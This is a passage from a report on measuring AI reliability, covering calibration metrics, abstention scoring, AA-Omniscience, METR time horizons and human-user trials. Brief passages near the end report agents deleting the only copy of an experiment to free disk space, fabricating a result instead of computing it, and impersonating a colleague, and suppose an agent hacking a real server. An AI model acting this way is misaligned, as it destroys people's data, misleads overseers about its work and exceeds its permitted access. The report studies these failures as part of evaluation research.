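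This is good evidence that an irrelevant clause can cause a specific failure without disabling everything else. Qu and Gomes describe the failure as a local fault rather than a general breakdown of reasoning. But choosing the right operations is a large part of solving a word problem, so the result does not show that the model's reasoning was intact. The internal evidence also cannot establish whether the clause was truly irrelevant.

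The finding may not apply to reasoning models, because neither Llama-3.3-70B nor the two smaller models used in the replications is a reasoning model. Outside researchers usually cannot repeat such experiments on the leading commercial models, because the companies do not release the internal activations.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Failure on a harder problem can also mislead evaluators. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. According to Islam and colleagues' summary, performance could collapse beyond a certain level of complexity even when the models had enough tokens left. Critics found explanations for some of the failures other than the lack of thinking that the title suggests.

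One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. A solver with a constant 0.5% chance of error on each move would complete the seven-disk puzzle 53% of the time (0.995¹²⁷) and the ten-disk puzzle 0.6% of the time. The rate of complete solutions can therefore collapse even if accuracy on each move stays the same.

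Very long answers also run into length limits. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen disks needs 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two tokens per move. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes stopped listing moves because of the length, and that they could write a short program to produce the full solution. A model that fails to list the moves may therefore still know the method. However, writing the program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program appears in many textbooks.

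Lawsen's strongest objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle. In some versions, six or more pairs of people had to cross in a boat that holds three, under rules about who may be left together. Those versions have no solution, so every model was bound to fail them, whatever its ability.

Some of the study's findings hold despite these objections. Models also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution, although they could solve Towers of Hanoi that needed 31 moves. Neither impossibility nor length explains that difference. Familiarity might explain it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise. The study supports the narrower claim that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing and performed unevenly on puzzles of similar length.

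Islam and colleagues dealt with the length problem by leaving out runs that hit a limit. This avoids counting a lack of space as a logical error, but it can leave very little evidence. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only three valid runs out of 20 on the longest chains. All three were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 44%. A user whose request hits the limit gets no answer, so an evaluator has to count those runs as failures when measuring reliability, even if they are left out when measuring reasoning.

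## Testing whether a model knows when it is wrong

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to check. The law firm from the earlier examples could let a model handle the contracts on which the model's confidence is high and send the others to a lawyer. First, the firm has to find out whether the model's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong, and whether that still holds for a new type of contract.

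### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 when it answers. This adds only a few tokens and works with any commercial model. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

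Testers can also run the question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as a measure of confidence. If seven of ten runs give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 70%. Repeated runs are expensive when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning each time. This method also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a wrong date, it may repeat it in all ten runs and appear certain.

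The third method uses the probabilities the model gave the tokens in its answer. It needs only one run, but many companies do not release these probabilities. They also depend on wording, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one date may split it between "3 May" and "May 3". A reasoning model's chain of thought usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final response, so the final tokens may have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

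Output probabilities may also become less informative on unfamiliar material. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that picks out names in financial text. As the text became less like the training data, the score for detecting errors from the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.764 to 0.637. Agreement between runs held up best, but it reached only 0.663 on tweets. The researchers trained this model only once.

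### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states these confidences:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 3 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

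Here n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. With the usual ten bins of equal width, the three answers at 65% fall in one bin. Two of them are right (66.7%), so the gap is 1.7 points. The other seven fall in the next bin. Their average confidence is 72.1% and their accuracy is 71.4%, so the gap is 0.7 points. The ECE is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.0 point, so the model is well calibrated.

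That figure depends on the bins. Putting all ten answers in one bin gives an ECE of 0, while using a separate bin for each of the three confidence levels gives 5 points. A faulty answer key can also make a model look overconfident.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

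A right answer at 65% adds 0.35² = 0.1225, and a wrong one adds 0.65² = 0.4225. The score is the average over the ten answers, about 0.21. Lower is better, although the Princeton reliability score subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, it gets its best expected Brier score by stating 70%, so exaggerating its confidence makes its expected score worse.

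AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the wrong answer has lower confidence than the right one, and 0.5 if they tie. The wrong answer at 65% has lower confidence than five right answers and ties with two, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. The one at 70% has lower confidence than two and ties with three, which gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The one at 75% ties with two, which gives 1. The AUROC is 10.5 ÷ 21 = 0.5, no better than random numbers. If a user accepted only the answers at 75%, one in three would still be wrong.

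Suppose a second model also gets seven of ten right, but states 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a cut-off of 93% would remove all its mistakes. Yet its ECE is 23.5 points and its Brier score is 0.245, both worse than the first model's. An evaluator could correct the second model's confidence levels by rescaling them on questions with known answers. Rescaling cannot help the first model, because it doesn't change how the answers rank. ECE matters most to someone who will read the confidence as a probability, and AUROC to someone who will use it to decide which answers to check.

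### Stated confidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 private four-option questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so more reasoning helped only up to a point.

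The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but a tie to three decimal places is weak evidence for that. They also report that five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model can do worse than this baseline, because a model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than both figures.

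The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which can change separately. The Princeton researchers found that calibration improved in recent models but discrimination did not improve consistently. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination alone, testing three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Their combined method averages two values, the agreement between runs and the mean stated confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC.

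| Tasks | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities group | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |
| Law only | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
| Business only | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.763 | 0.843 |

On average, combining stated confidence with agreement between runs worked better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. Law was an exception, because the models' stated confidence there was barely better than chance, and agreement over eight runs worked best. Law and business both belong to the humanities group, so the group average hides the difference between them.

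### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

Ordinary accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions scores 60% if it abstains on the other 40, but if it guesses, it can expect to get ten more right and score 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro give no credit for "I don't know".

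The alternative is to give 1 for a right answer, subtract L for a wrong one, and give 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With L = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, any guess with some chance of success raises the expected score. With L = 1, answering raises it only when confidence is above 50%. The threshold is 80% with L = 4 and 90% with L = 9. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. In the example above, with L = 1, the model that guesses would score 70 − 30 = 40 and the one that abstains would score 60.

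Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold so that models can adjust to it. This design tests whether a model can follow a stated tolerance for error. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tested systems that answer from retrieved documents, used L = 4 but did not tell the systems, to measure how the products behave by default, as sold.

The penalty should reflect the harm a wrong answer does. That harm varies between users, so a public benchmark cannot set a penalty that suits them all, but an organisation can estimate the harm in its own work. If a wrong answer costs the law firm nine times as much as a right one saves, the firm should set L at 9 and accept only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right.

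### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of scoring to 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers admit that its use may favour OpenAI's models. Each question has one short answer. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

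The models had no tools or documents. The prompt told them that saying they did not know was better than giving a wrong answer, but did not give the size of the penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, sets L = 1:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

It runs from −100 to 100. The researchers also reported a hallucination rate, the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct.

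Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The approximate figures in this table follow from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |

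Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 and GPT-5 but ranked first because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate, 26%, because it declined most of the many questions it could not answer. That rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong, since it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model by its results in their own field. That is sensible when the gap between models is large, but a narrow lead could be due to chance. Domains have 1,000 questions on average, and a score on that many has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

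A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The researchers call this a limitation and suggest lowering the penalty to 0.5. But the ranking is fair if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, since using most of the models would then have been worse than getting no answer. For medicine or law, a penalty of 1 is lenient, because it rewards answering at 51% confidence.

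Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which corrected faulty questions and removed those that were public or had become too easy. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

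In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. By the formula, about 12% of its responses were incorrect, out of the 21% that were not fully correct. Its hallucination rate was therefore more than half, similar to that of Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier, although the two rates are only roughly comparable because the question sets differ. Claude Fable 5.2 leads because it answers far more questions correctly, but it still tends to answer when it lacks the necessary knowledge.

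Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed closely by Gemini 4 Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. A model can get a low rate by rarely answering, so the rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

### How the prompt changes the balance

A model's tendency to abstain depends partly on its instructions. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 867 answerable questions and 213 with no supportable answer. Many of the 213 are about invented things, such as the artist of a mural in a town that does not exist. The main score is the share of all questions on which the model answers correctly or rightly abstains.

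Three prompts allowed abstention and differed mainly in wording and layout. With the standard prompt, Llama-3-8B abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions. With a shorter prompt that began with an instruction to answer "or explicitly abstain", it abstained on 73%. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%, but its main score rose from 35.5% to 44.4%. Qwen2.5-3B's main score was nearly the same with both prompts. The study's largest reported effect, 16.2 points for Llama-3-8B, is less informative because one of the prompts compared included an instruction to guess when unsure.

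Abstaining more is not always an improvement. Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question but also on 36% of the answerable ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. Still, only half of the answers it gave were correct, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 48 points.

The unanswerable questions may be too easy to recognise. A simple program that looked only at words and letter patterns separated them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, partly using words such as "observatory" and "festival". A model could therefore abstain because a question looks artificial. The models tested were small, from 0.25 to 24 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models ran with reasoning switched off. The results are a good reason to test several prompts, but they do not show how much wording affects a leading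 reasoning model.

### Confidence before and after answering

A system that decides whether to search for documents or call a more expensive model needs a confidence figure before the model answers. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared confidence stated before answering with confidence stated afterwards, when the model could see its answer. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

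| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

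Answering first usually made the models' confidence more accurate, most of all for Claude on mathematics, where its confidence before answering had been no better than chance. On logic, however, Claude's confidence became less accurate by both measures. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can create false certainty. Another possible cause is the limit of 450 tokens per answer, which may have cut off some solutions to difficult puzzles. With so little room to reason, the models may also have behaved differently than they do in normal use.

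Reasoning models blur the distinction between the two stages. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 leading models about their confidence on six benchmarks. On mathematics, the reasoning models tried to solve the problem in their chain of thought before stating their confidence. A developer who asks for confidence first to save money may therefore pay for most of the solution anyway.

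Moran and Whiting also found that confidence stopped predicting performance once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. The models' confidence seems to roughly reflect which questions are hard for all of them. A difference in confidence between two models on the same question is poor evidence that the more confident one will do better, so sending each question to the most confident model is risky.

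### Why a threshold may fail in another field

A confidence threshold can fail in a new domain even if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well there. Suppose that in both programming and law, three-quarters of a model's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones meet a threshold of 90% stated confidence. In programming, the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, so 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones are accepted, and 94% of the accepted answers are right. In law, it gets 40 of 100 right, so 30 right answers and 12 wrong ones are accepted, and 71% of the accepted answers are right.

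In practice, discrimination also varies by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured it for 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance level, on natural science. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four models on trivia questions and found that confidence was least informative on science and technology for all of them. Del and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence worked better in science than in the humanities. Their questions required more reasoning, so the type of question may matter as much as the subject.

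A question's subject can also affect calibration more than its language does. In Kale's study, translating the trivia questions into Marathi raised the ECE of GPT-5.4's confidence before answering only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.205. On 201 questions about local news in the Marathi-speaking region of India, it was 0.421. Kale notes that the local questions differed from the others in several ways, so local knowledge may not explain the whole increase.

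*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested whether thresholds carry over by setting them on MMLU-Pro and applying them to ARC, an easier set of science questions. No answer from the Qwen and Gemma models passed, which is safe but makes the system useless. One likely cause of such failures, according to *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), is that tasks have different numbers of options. The most probable of two options always has a probability of at least 50%, while the most probable of ten may have little more than 10%, so the same cut-off is not equally strict for both.

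Thresholds carry over better between similar tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on one benchmark of long factual answers and found that error rates stayed close to the targets on another. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) split each dataset in half and found that thresholds set on one half produced abstention rates on the other within 1.2 points of the target on average. The second result doesn't show that error rates were acceptable, because a model can abstain at the intended rate and still be wrong too often when it answers.

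An organisation therefore needs marked examples from each field where it will use a threshold. If it wants 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, it must check at least 45 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. If one answer is wrong, it must check about 77 in total. A broad showcase with a dozen questions per domain is too small to set a threshold this strict in any domain.

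## What scores across many domains leave unmeasured

A model can score well in every domain of a broad test and still fail in ways the test could not detect. A dozen short questions per domain will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks, or a mistake that causes damage fifty steps later. Broad tests also tend to leave out the people who will use the model, the harm its mistakes cause, and the changes in the next version.

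### Rare failures

If a model fails on a share p of tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when n is large the bound is about

p = 3 ÷ n

An evaluator who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs about 4,700 trials in total.

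| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 (one domain of a broad test) | 22% |
| 324 (27 such domains) | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The last row corresponds to 99.999% accuracy, the strictest figure that the Princeton researchers mention for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

The bound holds only for tasks like those in the trials, so the trials have to come from the conditions of use. Running each of 100 contracts 30 times gives 3,000 trials, but they would miss any failure that occurs only with an unusual kind of contract not included in the 100. To show that its model flags at least 99% of faulty contracts, the law firm would need to test it on about 300 faulty contracts and have it flag all of them. If the firm receives 2,000 contracts a year and 5% are faulty, collecting that many takes three years. It could collect them faster by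 deleting clauses from sound contracts, but then it has to assume that planted omissions are as hard to find as real ones.

Errors in marking also matter more when failures are rare. If a checker wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000, a perfect model will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 trials, so a person should review every reported failure. If the checker misses one real failure in ten, 3,000 trials with no reported failures only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 900.

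### Errors over many steps

Most questions in a broad test need one answer, while an agent that handles an insurance claim might take a hundred steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, the agent completes about 37% of its tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.99% of steps right.

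The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls this calculation a useful null model but not a confirmed law. Real agents depart from it mainly because they can correct their mistakes. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors before they matter has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step and completes 90% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs only 30% of them, it completes about 50%.

Errors also come in clusters. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong on average, but wrong steps come five in a row. A cluster then begins at about one step in 500, so 82% of 100-step tasks contain no errors, while the rest contain several. This fits the survey's description of long runs, which tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

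Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often agents recover from mistakes and how mistakes cluster in 2,518 runs on software repair, terminal tasks and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never detected it. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Software agents often overlooked their own errors but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback.

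The 30.5% figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves, because a step counted as a mistake only if it led the agent away from any path that could still solve the task. If an agent mistyped a command and immediately retyped it, the figure would not include that correction.

Agents can also ignore evidence that they have gone wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one case they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns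 waiting for a reply. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample included only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover from their errors.

Testing the steps separately does not fill this gap, because a step can become harder when it is part of a longer job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. Besides running complete tasks from start to finish, an evaluator can run a task at two lengths and compare accuracy on the shared steps.

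### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, measures how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes its length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

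Here t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and α and β are the values that best fit the curve. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half. This horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. But a model with a 27-hour horizon should still fail about half of the tasks of that length.

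METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon is also much shorter for the newer models in METR's data, which had its last logged update in May 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

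No one has published a 99% horizon. METR explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve from its two published points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because a slightly different curve would change it several times over, but it shows how little a 50% horizon reveals about work that has to succeed nearly every time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

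The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts.

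Each doubling of a model's time horizon does not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small error in its measured success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

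### What the curve cannot show about a single task

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring several successes in a row (pass^k) therefore shortens the horizon, but not drastically. An analysis that Zhao cites found that the 50% horizon is about 2.3 times shorter when all four runs must succeed.

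Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might have a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon would also always be 32% of the 50% horizon, which would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, but it is actually 25 minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

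Zhao shows that the curve cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a 50% risk per hour on the other half. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The hourly risk seems to drop from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, even though it stays constant within each task. Someone deciding when a person should check an agent's work needs results from checkpoints inside the task.

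METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In the November update, its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on those design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

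### People using the model

A test of the model alone leaves out the person who asks the question and acts on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference this makes in a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

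The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model named at least one relevant condition, first when it received the full scenario and then in conversation with a participant. The last column is for the model alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
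| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

Part of the loss happened because participants left out information, as they did at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34% of those suggestions were correct, and participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39%. The models also made errors. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

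Tests without human users did not predict these results. The models scored above 80% on some sets of medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using the models scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, the scores were higher than those with real people and only weakly related to them.

All three models date from spring 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but a higher exam score would not show that they do, because the models in the trial already did well when they were given all the facts.

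Other trials suggest that the effect depends on the product and the user. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public judged how urgently a patient needed care. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker, but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) studied 46 doctors who made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The model's help raised their accuracy overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. None of these results shows how well the public would do with the leading models of late 2026.

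To fill this gap, an evaluator can randomly assign real users to work with or without the model and compare both groups with the model alone. The law firm, for example, could show half its lawyers the model's flags and see which group misses fewer clauses.

### The harm a failure does

Two agents pay a company's invoices. Agent A makes a $20 mistake on 5% of them, which costs an average of $1 per invoice. Agent B makes a mistake on only 1%. Most of its mistakes also cost $20, but one in 50 sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier. Its average cost is

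0.01 × (0.98 × $20 + 0.02 × $50,000) = $10.20 per invoice

Agent B is more accurate but does ten times as much damage, and there is a 94% chance that it would not make the expensive mistake in a test of 300 invoices. An evaluator therefore has to weight failures by their harm and deliberately test the agent in situations where a severe mistake is possible. Even a harm-weighted average isn't enough where one failure could be disastrous, so the Princeton researchers report severity separately.

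An agent can also pass a task while doing harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark recorded the task as solved. Another agent passed after making up a result instead of computing it.

The risk extends beyond benchmarks. METR has independently investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A score for hacking skill may not show whether an agent stays within its limits. Suppose an agent is told to break into a practice server during a security exercise, but a configuration mistake leaves the agent connected to the internet. If it breaks into a real company's server, it may score as well as an agent that attacks only the practice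 one.

To measure severity, the evaluator lists the actions an agent must never take, grades other actions by how much harm they do and how easily someone can undo them, and searches the logs of both successful and failed runs. The test environment should contain things worth protecting, such as files without a backup, because otherwise the test cannot reveal carelessness.

### New versions

A result applies to one model version in one setup. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and testing software in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The estimates changed, though most stayed within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had affected its measurements.

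This makes rare failures even harder to rule out. At 2,000 contracts a year, the law firm would need 18 months to collect 3,000 trials. At the current pace, the time horizons METR measures would double five times in that period, and the firm would probably have replaced its model before it had collected all the trials.

The firm can keep a private set of old contracts and rerun it whenever the model, the instructions or the surrounding software changes. It should compare the results contract by contract. Suppose a new version misses nine faulty contracts that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Even a split of five and five matters, because the lawyers may have learned to double-check the kinds of contract on which the old version failed. The firm also needs to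 add new contracts occasionally, since suppliers change their forms.

### Whether broad scores still predict usefulness

Defenders of broad tests can accept all these gaps and still argue that models with higher scores tend to be more useful. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides some direct evidence for this, though on only one task. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

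*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, argues that benchmark scores put models in roughly the right order but cannot show how much better one is than another. A gain of a few points might make no difference to a user, or it might mean that the model can now work alone.

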